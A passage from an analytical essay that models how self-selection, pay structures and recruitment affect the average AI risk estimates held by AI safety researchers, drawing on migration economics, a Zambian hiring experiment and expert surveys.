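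Very different weights can give the same ρ, so the field's average is weak evidence about why people joined. Suppose safety researchers' average risk estimate were 20%. On the baseline this is a shift of 1.04 standard deviations, which requires a ρ of 0.39. Belief could then be one of six or seven unrelated influences of equal weight. Alternatively, belief could have no influence, and people could enter purely out of long-term concern, with a correlation of 0.39 between concern and worry.

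### How much the baseline matters

Under the same formula, the unobserved term u reduces the shift when it is unrelated to belief. With four equal, unrelated traits, the average is 28% without u. It falls to 24% if u varies as much as each trait, and to 18% if u accounts for half of the variance of the index.

The share entering and the spread of opinion matter more. This table keeps ρ at 0.5 and the population's average at 5%, and changes the other two assumptions:

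| Share entering | Standard deviation 1.0 | Standard deviation 1.5 | Standard deviation 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 16% | 23% |
| 1% | 17% | 28% | 43% |
| 0.1% | 22% | 40% | 60% |

The shift in standard deviations is the same across each row, but a standard deviation is a larger change in the risk estimate when opinions vary more. Even modest selection will produce a very worried field if researchers disagree widely about AI risk. If they mostly agree, even a small field can't differ much from the population it is drawn from. The share entering also depends partly on who is counted as plausibly able to enter. If that group is defined to include ten times as many people, a field that was 1% of it becomes 0.1%.

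Like the 5% baseline, all these percentages are averages of log-odds, converted back to probabilities. With four equal, unrelated traits, a plain average of the percentages would be about 33% for entrants instead of 28%, and about 10% for the reference population instead of 5%. The gap is about 23 percentage points on either measure, so the choice matters little here if both groups are averaged the same way. Comparing the population's plain average of 10% with the field's log-odds average of 28% would make the gap look about a fifth smaller, at 18 points.

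### Does selection cut both ways?

People sometimes object that selection must distort both groups. If worried people have gone into the safety field, the researchers who remain elsewhere are those who were not worried, so their average risk estimate is too low for the same reason that the field's is too high.

The direction is right, but the size is very different. The shifts of the two groups, each multiplied by the size of its group, must cancel out, because together the groups make up the whole reference population. If a share s enters, the people who stay out shift by

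−ρλ × s / (1 − s).

If four equally weighted, unrelated traits determine who enters the field and 1% of people enter, the average among those who stay out shifts by −1.33/99, or −0.013 standard deviations. Their average risk estimate is 4.9% instead of 5%. Even if belief alone determined who entered, it would be 4.8%.

The objection is stronger when a larger share of the reference population enters the field. If 10% entered, those who stayed out would have an average risk estimate of 4.3%, and the entrants 16%. If half entered, the two groups' averages would be equally far from the population average, in opposite directions. Half could enter in a narrow population, such as the former students of one professor who works on safety.

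Selection also matters when the comparison group is itself selected. Most people who stay out of the safety field have done nothing to show that they are unworried, but people who join a company racing to build the most capable models may have. Suppose that 10% of the reference population does such work, and that the index that determines who does it has a correlation of −0.3 with the risk estimate. These people would be 0.53 standard deviations below average and would put the risk at 2.3%. Comparing them with a safety field averaging 28% would give a gap of 1.86 standard deviations, more than a quarter of which would come from selection into the companies. Comparing the safety field with the whole reference population avoids this problem.

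### Shift is different from error

Neither group's average need be correct. Call the probability that the available evidence best supports the "right" estimate, and measure a group's error as its average log-odds minus the log-odds of the right estimate. Then

error of the safety field = error of the reference population + average shift.

The shift equals the field's error only if the reference population is right on average. With four equal, unrelated traits, selection raises the average estimate from 5% in the population to 28% in the field. If the right estimate is 28%, the field is right and the population underestimates the risk. Measured in log-odds, the field is closer to the truth if the right estimate is above about 12.5%, the halfway point between the two averages.

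Whether selection makes the field's average risk estimate less accurate than the population's depends on why people disagreed in the first place. If everyone has seen the same evidence and estimates differ only through random errors in judgement, as likely to be too high as too low, the population's average is about right and the people who enter the field are disproportionately those who erred upwards. If estimates differ because some people have studied the subject, and study makes people more worried for good reasons, the entrants are disproportionately the well informed. The weights, the correlations and the average shift of 1.33 standard deviations could be the same in both cases.

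For the same reason, one can't correct the field's average by subtracting the shift. Subtracting 1.33 standard deviations from 28% gives 5%, which is what the reference population already believed.

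## How do research skill and pay change who enters and what they believe?

The calculations so far assumed that safety jobs pay everyone the same fraction of what they could earn elsewhere. But technology companies pay their best researchers many times as much as their ordinary ones, while pay at safety non-profits seems to vary much less. This difference affects how skilled the people who enter the safety field are, and may also affect how worried they are.

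### Borjas's three cases

Suppose three researchers could earn $100,000, $400,000 and $1.6 million at technology companies, and $150,000, $300,000 and $600,000 in safety work. If they care only about pay, the first enters safety work and the other two stay out, although both would be better at it. This happens because pay rises with skill in both occupations, but faster at technology companies.

Borjas worked out when this happens. Williams explains that earlier work, which expected migrants to be more able than those who stayed, assumed that ability has the same effect on earnings in both countries. Borjas dropped that assumption.

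In the equations below, the best job outside the safety field takes the place of the home country, and safety work takes the place of the destination. Write σ_O and σ_S for the standard deviations of log pay outside and in safety, and r for the correlation between the two. The standard deviation of the difference between a person's two log salaries is then

σ_D = √(σ_O² + σ_S² − 2rσ_Oσ_S).

People enter when that difference is large enough to cover the cost of moving. Compared with the whole reference population, the entrants' average log pay differs by

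- outside pay: (σ_Oσ_S/σ_D) × (r − σ_O/σ_S) × λ
- safety pay: (σ_Oσ_S/σ_D) × (σ_S/σ_O − r) × λ

where λ is the selection intensity, 2.67 if 1% enter. These are the ρλ formula again, with each kind of pay in place of the risk estimate. Everything outside the middle brackets is positive, so the brackets decide whether entrants are above or below average. There are three possible combinations:

| Case | Condition | σ_O | σ_S | r | Entrants' outside pay, in SDs | Entrants' safety pay, in SDs |
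|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive selection | r > σ_O/σ_S | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | +1.19 | +2.38 |
| Negative selection | r > σ_S/σ_O | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | −2.38 | −1.19 |
| "Refugee" selection | r below both ratios | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −2.34 | +0.78 |

Borjas's example of positive selection was highly skilled people moving from Western Europe to the United States. The safety field would similarly attract the more highly skilled researchers if safety employers paid a bigger premium for skill than technology companies did.

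In negative selection, pay rises more steeply with skill at home than abroad, so the people who leave are those who give up the least by going. Borjas had in mind low-skilled migrants drawn by the American welfare system. With the numbers in the table, the typical entrant to the safety field could earn only about 9% of the median outside salary if they worked elsewhere, and would earn 55% of what the median researcher could earn in safety.

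Borjas thought the refugee case might apply to countries that had recently had a Communist takeover, where skills that once paid well might no longer do so. The equivalent in AI safety is a strong researcher who would earn little elsewhere, such as a philosopher who is very good at working out what it would mean for a machine to have goals.

Besides the mixed Norwegian results, Williams cites work by Chiquiar and Hanson on Mexicans who moved to the United States. The model predicts negative selection for them, but the evidence went against that prediction.

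### Pay in 2026

Pay for AI research is extremely unequal. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives rough estimates from about $50,000 a year for a postdoctoral researcher to more than $30 million for a star at a leading AI company. Most of the star's colleagues earn around $1 million. The figures come from salary surveys, a website that tracks pay at technology companies and, for the stars, news reports.

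Such gaps can arise from smaller gaps in skill. Epoch AI attributes them partly to what the economist Sherwin Rosen called the superstar effect, which requires that one person's work can reach a very large market and that employers can't replace one excellent worker with several good ones. Both conditions hold in AI research. A single improvement to a model reaches everyone who uses it, and companies have only enough computing power for a limited number of large experiments. Suppose a company can run ten at a time, and a star learns something useful from three of them while a very good researcher does so from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they would get the same two insights.

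Other explanations may account for part of the gap. Top researchers know the results of expensive experiments that competitors have not run, and many of them manage teams. Epoch AI also says it knows of no good way to measure researcher quality.

Safety non-profits pay well, but within a much narrower range. METR (2026), which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, advertises base salaries of $285,548 to $503,116 for research staff. The top of that range is 1.8 times the bottom, while Epoch AI's stars earn some thirty times as much as their colleagues. *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026), a blog post critical of METR, reports that a newer posting for a cyberforensics specialist went up to $578,583. METR also says it may pay exceptional researchers much more than the stated range, so its real pay range is wider than the advertised one.

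If the logarithm of outside pay varies twice as much as that of safety pay, selection is negative whenever r is above 0.5. An r that high is plausible for machine-learning engineering, where safety work and outside work need much the same skills. For more philosophical or policy-oriented work, r is probably lower, which gives the refugee case. In both cases, sorting on pay alone would fill the safety field with people who could not earn much elsewhere.

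Epoch AI's range probably overstates how much outside pay varies. A postdoc on $50,000 who is good enough for METR could presumably get an offer from a technology company too, and that offer is the outside pay that matters. Many young researchers do take such offers. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science*, cite a model based on nearly seven million papers. Researchers about five years into their careers whose work was among the most cited were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. (Some of them may have joined safety teams there, so this is not a measure of talent lost to safety.)

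### What sorting on pay does to beliefs

Pay affects the field's average risk estimate if people who could earn more are more or less worried than others. In the table's negative case, pay has a standard deviation of 1 outside safety and 0.5 in safety, and the two kinds of pay have a correlation of 0.8. Suppose the risk estimate has a correlation of 0.2 with both, so that more capable researchers tend to be slightly more worried.

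The standardised risk estimate has a covariance of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 with log safety pay and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 with log outside pay. Entry depends on log safety pay minus log outside pay, and the estimate's covariance with this difference is −0.1. Dividing by the difference's standard deviation, σ_D = 0.67, gives a correlation of −0.15 between the estimate and the entry index. If 1% enter, their average estimate shifts by −0.15 × 2.67, or about −0.4 standard deviations. In the baseline case, entrants put the risk at 2.8%, compared with 5% in the reference population.

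If more capable researchers are instead slightly less worried, both correlations are −0.2, the average shift is +0.4, and the entrants put the risk at 8.7%. The same pay scales can make the field more or less worried than the population, depending on a correlation too weak to notice in everyday life.

The risk estimate need not be equally correlated with safety pay and outside pay. People who have thought hard about how AI could go wrong may be both more worried and better at safety work, without being worth more to a company that sells chatbots. If the risk estimate had a correlation of 0.4 with safety pay and 0.2 with outside pay, the two effects would cancel and sorting on pay would not change the average risk estimate.

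A shift of 0.4 is small compared with the 1.33 that four independent, equally weighted traits produce. Pay has larger effects by changing the share of people who enter and how much their beliefs count in the decision.

### Higher pay in the safety field

If safety employers raise salaries, people give up less by entering the field, so some who were just below the threshold now enter. With four independent traits of equal weight, the selection intensity falls from 2.67 to 2.06 when the field grows from 1% to 5% of the reference population. The average shift in each trait falls from 1.33 to 1.03 standard deviations, and the field's average risk estimate falls from 28% to 20%.

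Nobody in this example has changed their mind. The original entrants, who would have come for less money, still average 28%, but there are now four newcomers for each of them. The newcomers average 18%, so they are less worried than the original entrants but still much more worried than the reference population.

Attracting five times as many people would take a large rise in pay. If outside pay doubles with each standard deviation and safety employers start by paying 60% of it, they would have to pay about 84%. If returns diminish as 80,000 Hours supposes, each person in the larger field would achieve about a fifth as much, so pay would have to rise further. Employers would also need enough jobs to offer.

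METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said that the organisation could raise the money it needed but was short of people, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of an August 2026 Business Insider report. METR had 35 staff and wanted to be many times larger. Its president, Chris Painter, said that its pay was close to what companies offer, except that it could not give employees shares. He thought more people might leave companies for METR if there were a clear system of regulation.

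The missing shares may explain much of the difficulty. Someone who earns $1 million a year at an AI company and moves to METR for $500,000 gives up $500,000 a year. Removing a millionth of the risk is worth $8,000 to Elena from the earlier example (her 20% risk estimate times $40,000). A person with her beliefs and concern would take this pay cut only if they expected to remove more than 62 millionths of the risk each year, over six times what Elena expected of herself. A star researcher earning $30 million who made the same move would have to expect to remove 0.37% of the risk each year.

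An extra $100,000 from METR might therefore persuade some people in the first position, but it wouldn't persuade the star. The shortage could also be unrelated to pay. If only a few hundred people in the world have the skills METR needs, most of those willing to do the work may already be doing it.

### A wider spread of outside pay

Outside pay has more influence on who enters when it is more unequal, because its weight in the entry index, measured in standard deviations, grows in proportion to its spread. The table shows the effect of widening the spread of log outside pay, starting from four independent traits of equal weight and keeping the share who enter at 1%.

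| Spread of log outside pay | ρ | Average shift | Entrants' average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 0.50 | 1.33 | 28% |
| Twice as wide | 0.38 | 1.01 | 19% |
| Three times as wide | 0.29 | 0.77 | 14% |

The field becomes less worried because more of its members are there for lack of a well-paid alternative. Epoch AI expects the superstar effect to strengthen as more people use AI and use it more heavily, so the spread in pay may well widen.

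This result depends on pay and belief being unrelated. If people with low outside pay tended to be more worried, with a correlation of 0.2, the field's average would fall from 34% at the original spread to 28% at twice the spread. This fall is smaller than when pay and belief are unrelated, because selection for low pay would also bring in worried people.

General ability cancelled out of the entry index only because pay rose in proportion to it. If pay rises faster than ability, as it does under the superstar effect, ability stays in the index.

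Suppose Ivan would remove 25 millionths of the risk a year and give up $50,000 in pay. With Elena's level of concern, he enters if he puts the risk above 5%. Hana is twice as good as Ivan at any kind of research, but because of the superstar effect she would give up ten times as much pay, $500,000. With the same level of concern, she enters only if she puts the risk above 25%. Few people like Hana will enter, and those who do will think the risk is high, care a great deal about preventing a catastrophe, or both.

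### Safety jobs inside AI companies

People who work on safety at an AI company may give up little or no pay. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems* describes an OpenAI safety researcher job paying $295,000 to $445,000 and compares this to what senior machine-learning engineers earn at such companies. An engineer who changes teams within a company might keep the same salary and shares.

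If every safety job paid as much as the person could earn elsewhere, outside pay would no longer affect the choice, leaving three of the four traits. With equal weights, the index correlation would rise from 0.50 to 0.58. If the share of people entering the field stayed at 1%, the field's average risk estimate would rise from 28% to 35%. But better pay should also attract more people. If the share rose to 5%, the average would be 24%, below the 28% before pay improved.

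Both figures depend on the assumption that safety jobs go to the people who most want them. Under the product rule, someone who gives up nothing by entering the field gains even if they put the risk at 0.1%. If nobody had to give anything up, far more people would want safety jobs than could get them, and researchers' beliefs would depend mainly on whom employers hired.

### A recruitment experiment in Zambia

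Governments and charities have long worried that good pay or prospects will attract the wrong people. In 2010 Zambia created a civil service job for community health workers in remote areas. Informal workers, often volunteers, had done similar work there before. The health ministry's director of human resources wondered about the new recruits, "Will they be connected to the community?"

In *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent*, Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020) varied the recruitment posters for a health worker job across 48 districts. In half the districts, chosen at random, the posters invited people to "boost your career" and listed the senior medical posts that a health worker might later reach. In the other half, the posters asked whether people wanted to serve their community. The job and entry requirements were the same, and neither poster mentioned a salary.

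All the recruits then trained together for a year and learned the same things about promotion. Since everyone now had the same prospects, differences in their later work should come from who applied and was hired.

The experimenters gathered data on the 1,585 applicants who came to an interview. They measured prosociality, or concern for others, by asking whether applicants expected to be in the community in five to ten years and how much they thought their own interests overlapped with the community's. Local panels chose two people for each health post.

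| | Career posters | Community posters |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants' exam score | 24.8 | 23.3 |
| Applicants' prosociality | 2.34 | 2.51 |
| Exam score of those the panels chose | 27.2 | 25.6 |
| Prosociality of those the panels chose | 2.55 | 2.55 |
| Prosociality if chosen at random (median of 1,000 draws) | 2.46 | 2.54 |

The career posters drew applicants who had better exam results but were, on average, about a quarter of a standard deviation less prosocial. Yet the panels chose equally prosocial people from both groups, and those recruited with career posters were more able.

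Ashraf and colleagues explain this with a model much like Roy's. Able people can do well in other jobs, so they apply for community health work only if they care a lot about the community. Less able people have fewer alternatives and may apply for the career alone. Ability and prosociality therefore go together among the best applicants, even if they are unrelated in the population. The panels chose mostly for ability and got prosocial people as a result. Ranking in the top three on exam results raised an applicant's chance of selection by 15 to 19 percentage points, compared with only 3 to 7 for ranking in the top three on prosociality.

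Recruits from the career districts also made an average of 94 more household visits each over 18 months than the other group, which averaged 319. The share of underweight children under five in the career districts fell by 25% relative to the other districts.

The experiment gives good reason to think that career prospects did not ruin the quality of recruits, but only weak evidence that they attracted less prosocial applicants. The difference in applicants' prosociality had a p-value of 0.24, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. The gap appeared only among less skilled applicants, as the experimenters' model predicted, but the data were too imprecise to rule out that there was no gap at any skill level.

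Salaries have had different effects in different places. According to Ashraf and colleagues, Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013) found that higher salaries in Mexico's civil service attracted better qualified candidates who were just as prosocial. In Zambia, the average applicant was, if anything, less prosocial, and the gap disappeared only when panels selected among the applicants.

Deserranno (2019) found the opposite for a charity job that combined health promotion with selling goods. According to Ashraf and colleagues' account of the study, prosocial candidates were less likely to apply when people expected the job to pay more. High earnings may have made the job look more like sales and less like charity. If so, the effect of pay depends partly on what people infer from it about the job, which an index with a fixed weight on pay leaves out.

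### The dispute over high salaries

The same question divides people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much of the non-profit work in AI safety. Some of its organisations pay salaries close to those in the technology industry, while others deliberately pay much less.

Supporters of low pay argue that it tests commitment. Someone who gives up half their income to work at a charity probably believes in its aims and will keep working towards them when nobody is checking, whereas someone attracted by the salary may steer the work towards whatever helps their career. High salaries also leave less money for other things, and donors may dislike charity workers earning several times what they do. High pay could also make employees less willing to conclude that their organisation's work is useless, if no other charity would pay them half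 as much.

Supporters of higher pay argue that the best researchers are worth far more than the extra salary. If a charity saves $200,000 by hiring someone half as productive to lead an important project, it has probably made a bad bargain. They add that low pay tests for more than commitment, because it keeps out people with children, debts or relatives to support and is easier to accept for those with family money. METR takes this side, promising base salaries "competitive with top AI labs" on its *Careers* page.

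The experiments support higher pay, as long as employers choose carefully among applicants. In Zambia, offering better career prospects produced recruits who were more able and no less prosocial, and in Mexico, higher salaries attracted better-qualified candidates with no apparent drawback. Deserranno's result is the best evidence for supporters of low pay, and it comes from a charity, the kind of employer most like their own.

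Both sides mostly discuss whether employees care enough, and neither addresses how low pay affects the field's beliefs. An employer who sees somebody take a large pay cut can't tell whether that person is unusually altruistic, puts the risk at, say, 60%, or overestimates what they can achieve. Low pay meant to attract altruists will therefore also attract people who think the risk is high and people who overrate themselves.

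This matters more if the organisation publishes estimates of how dangerous AI is than if it only needs hard work from its staff, because it has chosen the experts behind those estimates partly for believing that the danger is high.

### From prosociality to belief

None of these experiments measured what applicants believed about the problem they would work on. In Zambia, applicants presumably all agreed that children get malaria. Prosociality corresponds most closely to concern in the product rule, so applying the results to risk estimates requires further argument.

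The basic logic does carry over, because belief and concern enter the product in the same way. If able people have better alternatives, they need either more concern or a higher risk estimate to enter the field. Better safety pay should then attract applicants who are less worried on average, while the most able applicants remain as worried as before. If employers choose mainly for general ability, those hired might be no less worried than under low pay. The fall from 28% to 20% calculated above would then occur among applicants but be much smaller among those hired.

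The applicants in Zambia had much worse alternatives than AI researchers do. About 70% of them were farmers, and just over half of the people with the necessary schooling had been out of work or in unpaid work during the previous year. A civil service career was a large improvement on what most of them had, so even a poster could affect who applied. AI researchers who could earn millions have less reason to notice a higher salary at a non-profit, and the most able among them may not apply even at that salary.

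How worried staff are also depends on the kind of skill employers look for. Hana needs a high risk estimate to enter because she is excellent at everything and gives up a great deal. Grace, in the earlier example, entered with an estimate of only 3% because her talent was specifically for safety work. Employers who hire people like Hana get very worried staff, while those who hire people like Grace get staff who are less worried than the average applicant. The Zambian result applies only to hiring people like Hana, because in the model behind it, ability makes people productive in every occupation.

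Finally, an employer who wants prosocial staff prefers more prosociality to less, whereas a safety organisation should want accurate risk estimates, which may be higher or lower than those of its applicants. A finding that better pay doesn't change the beliefs of new staff would reassure an employer who feared losing committed people, but disappoint someone who hoped it would bring in a wider range of opinion.

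## What has been measured about the four traits and their links?

Many researchers have asked AI experts how likely they think a catastrophe is, but far fewer have also asked them about their talents, values and pay. Some of the model's inputs therefore rest on large surveys, while others, such as the correlation of 0.4 between the risk estimate and long-term concern, are assumptions.

### Risk estimates inside the safety field

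The Summit on Existential Security is a small gathering of leading figures in AI safety and the study of other threats to human survival. In February 2026 its organisers asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, the median estimate was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people said 70% or more.

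The question did not mention AI, so the answers also cover nuclear war, engineered diseases and all other causes. Respondents also understood disempowerment differently. One did not count a future without present-day humans as disempowerment if human preferences still shaped it. Another put extinction alone below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment.

The attendees were leaders in the safety field, not a random sample of it. A critic objected that the organisers had partly chosen people who shared the outlook of effective altruism and a few research centres close to it, a cluster the critic thought represents perhaps 30% of thinking on the subject. Another commenter wondered whether leading thinkers from other groups, such as campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine-learning researchers, had attended. An organiser accepted that the guest list favoured the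 cluster, but thought this was fair for an event about existential risk. More pause campaigners would probably have raised the average and more academics would have lowered it, so it is hard to say which way the guest list biased the result.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, both inside and outside AI safety. They were about 10% of those Field had emailed. Respondents rated their agreement with a series of statements on a scale from 1 to 5. On the statement that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57.

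The safety researchers were 1.3 standard deviations below the average of the whole sample. This is almost exactly the average shift in the earlier example with four equal, unrelated traits, but the match is probably a coincidence. Safety researchers made up 9% of the sample, or about ten people, and most came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge. With so few people, the true gap could easily be 0.7 or 2 standard deviations.

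### Risk estimates outside the field

The best-known figure for AI researchers in general comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). Respondents estimated the probability of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, each answering one of three randomly assigned wordings. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the survey, the median was 10% for one wording and 5% for the other two. The most general wording, which specified neither a deadline nor a particular way this could happen, had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

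About 15% of the researchers contacted took part, so worried researchers might be overrepresented. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined. He thought they promoted the idea that AI is an existential threat, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

A tiny informal poll suggested that objections of this kind might account for 10% of non-respondents, though AI Impacts doubts the share is that high. If it were, these people would number about 1,700, or 8.6% of the 20,000 researchers contacted. If they all put the risk below 5% and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the true median would be the answer at the respondents' 45th percentile, which was also 5%. The median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects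 of smarter-than-human machines, and who are unlikely to have taken part out of worry.

Newer expert figures exist, but for a different event. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives results from the ninth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, carried out in May and June 2026. The panel includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting political and economic events. They estimated the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert answered as follows:

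| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (AI is a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

An expert who thought these two scenarios equally likely and agreed with both medians would put the risk by 2100 at 6%. The published medians combine all the experts' answers, so they can't show whether safety specialists answered differently from the rest.

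Someone who puts existential risk at 5% may still worry more about other things. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) surveyed 4,260 people who had published AI papers, in the summer of 2024, and asked what worried them most. Only 3.4% of the answers concerned existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use and 8.8% for misinformation. Including all the related categories, which are alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and disempowerment, raises the existential risk share to at most 12%.

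The two survey teams have criticised each other. O'Donovan and colleagues think that asking researchers for a probability treats them as forecasters and hides how uncertain they are. AI Impacts replies that its response rate was higher (15% against 4%) and that it did more to avoid attracting only people with strong views. O'Donovan and colleagues give their rate as 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire. The two sets of results are compatible, because a researcher can put the probability of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. The probability is more useful for the model, which uses a risk estimate as an input but doesn't use a ranking of worries.

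### Why the gap is not simply 20 percentage points

The Summit's 25% is 20 percentage points higher than the 2023 median of 5%, a difference of 1.85 in log-odds. But the Summit question covered all causes up to 2100, whereas Grace and colleagues asked only about AI and set no deadline in two of their three wordings, including the one that produced this 5%. The surveys were also more than two years apart.

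The difference in the causes covered could alone account for more than a quarter of the gap in log-odds. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel attributed about two-thirds of this century's catastrophic risk to AI if progress is rapid, and 30% if it is slow. If two-thirds of the Summit's 25% came from AI, the figure for AI would be 17% and the gap would shrink to 1.3. Summit attendees may well attribute a larger share to AI than the panel did, in which case the gap would shrink less.

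Deadlines and definitions can matter even more. In a 2023 project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. After eight weeks of discussion, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. When asked about severe negative effects from AI in the next thousand years, such as a major fall in population or very low well-being, the groups gave medians of 40% and 30%. In log-odds, the gap between the groups was 5.3 on the first question and 0.4 on the second. Much of the difference was about timing. The worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450.

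Experts give higher probabilities of catastrophe when the bar for what counts as one is lower. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. According to PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, $100 billion of financial damage was enough to count as catastrophic. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a much lower probability for 2030, 1% or less.

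The answer format also affects estimates, at least for people unused to probabilities. Members of the public gave a median estimate of existential risk of 5% under one phrasing and 1 in 15 million under another. The phrasings differed in the example probabilities shown and in whether people answered in percentages or odds.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the audience of an event at Harvard University with the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. Before the event, the audience's median estimate was in the 40–60% range, compared with the researchers' 5%. The event attracted people already interested in the subject, and attending took only an evening rather than a commitment to a career. The audience's question also added a remark about AI advancing "unimpeded" and offered a choice of ranges instead of a free answer. It is unclear how much of the gap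 comes from who attended and how much from the wording.

Measuring the average shift requires asking both groups the same question at the same time. Field did this, but used a five-point scale instead of asking for a probability.

### How much AI researchers disagree

The baseline assumes a standard deviation of 1.5 in log-odds, but the 2023 survey suggests that opinions vary more. The baseline's plain average is about 10%, while the surveyed researchers averaged 16.2%. Matching their average with the same median of 5% requires a standard deviation of about 2.4.

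A second check uses the share of AI Impacts respondents who gave catastrophic outcomes more than a 10% chance, which was roughly 40% according to Field. With a median of 5%, that share requires a standard deviation of about 3. Both calculations are rough because people like round numbers such as 5% and 10%, and some who answered 50% may have meant only that they had no idea.

With four equal, unrelated traits and 1% of people entering, a standard deviation of 2.4 would raise the field's average from 28% to 56%. With this wider spread, less selection would also explain any given gap. If we take the Summit's 25% at face value, the index correlation would have to be 0.46 with the baseline spread but only 0.29 with the wider one.

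### Worry and knowledge of safety research

Comparative advantage in safety work has no direct measurement. The nearest substitute is how much people know about the subject.

Field asked respondents how familiar they were with terms from safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as not being switched off. Only 21% knew it at least fairly well. Respondents more familiar with it were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated (correlation −0.23). A correlation of this size accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers, although Field calls the link between unfamiliarity and low concern strong.

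Even this is probably too high for the reference population, because about 9% of Field's sample were safety researchers, compared with 1% in the baseline. These researchers were 1.3 standard deviations less inclined than the average respondent to think the risks overstated. If they also knew the term 1.5 standard deviations better than the average respondent, their presence alone would produce a correlation of about −0.2, compared with −0.02 in a population with 1% safety researchers. The correlation among everyone else might be close to zero.

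Field thinks some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research, but people who are already worried have more reason to read it, and safety researchers learn the terms at work. Field also had respondents read one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a news story that avoided existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance, and a few minutes of reading is a weak test of what years of study would do.

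The more concerned respondents were also slightly less familiar with standard machine-learning concepts. If that reflects what people are good at, the most worried have a comparative advantage in safety work, and the indirect shift from comparative advantage is positive. The earlier example, in which sceptics were best suited to safety work, would then be unrealistic. But people can know a subject's vocabulary without being good at research in it.

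### Worry and long-term concern

In the model, a correlation of 0.4 between the risk estimate and long-term concern was enough to raise the field's average from 28% to 40%, but none of the surveys measured this correlation. The evidence on values comes mostly from effective altruists, who are easier to survey because many of them use the same websites.

AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* describes two surveys from 2024. One covered about 125 alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people intend, and the other covered about 250 effective altruists who do no technical alignment work. AE Studio recruited almost all of them through posts on two online forums and donated $40 to charity for each person who qualified.

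The effective altruists valued compassion significantly more than the alignment researchers did, and they were more agreeable and conscientious. So concern for others may not be what separates people who go into alignment from other altruists. But men outnumbered women by almost nine to one among the alignment researchers and by two to one among the effective altruists. Since women tend to score higher on agreeableness, part of the difference may come from the groups' sex ratios.

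Only about a quarter of the effective altruists agreed that their movement should focus mainly on causes that benefit the long term, but they predicted that over 40% would agree. They rated global health and animal welfare as more promising causes than AI risk, though most still considered AI risk somewhat promising. Altruism and worry about AI evidently don't always go together. However, these questions were about what a movement should do, not how much weight a person gives to future generations.

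The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, also provides indirect evidence. About 42% of its experts and 9% of its superforecasters said they had attended an effective altruism meetup. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, compared with 0.38% for the superforecasters. Ties to the movement could explain the disagreement, but these figures alone don't show that they do.

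But the 42% covers all 80 experts, only 32 of whom specialised in AI. The others worked on subjects such as disease, nuclear weapons and climate. The gap between 3% and 0.38% is 2.1 in log-odds. If the AI experts had attended at the same rate as the rest, attendance would have to raise a person's log-odds by over 6 to explain the whole gap, enough to take someone from 0.38% to about 70%. So either far more of the AI experts had attended, or most of the disagreement had other causes.

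Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists and superforecasters barely changed each other's views during four months of discussion. In the 2023 project, the worried participants and the sceptics differed in how far they trusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The Forecasting Research Institute also noticed that the sceptics tended to finish tasks on time and spend longer on each question, and suspected that they were more conscientious. Some early reviewers guessed that the worried group was more open to new experiences. The institute had no personality scores to check either idea.

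AE Studio found that alignment researchers scored higher than the general public on conscientiousness and openness. This comparison doesn't help much here, because the reference population is people like machine-learning researchers, who may well score higher than the public too.

### Worry and outside pay

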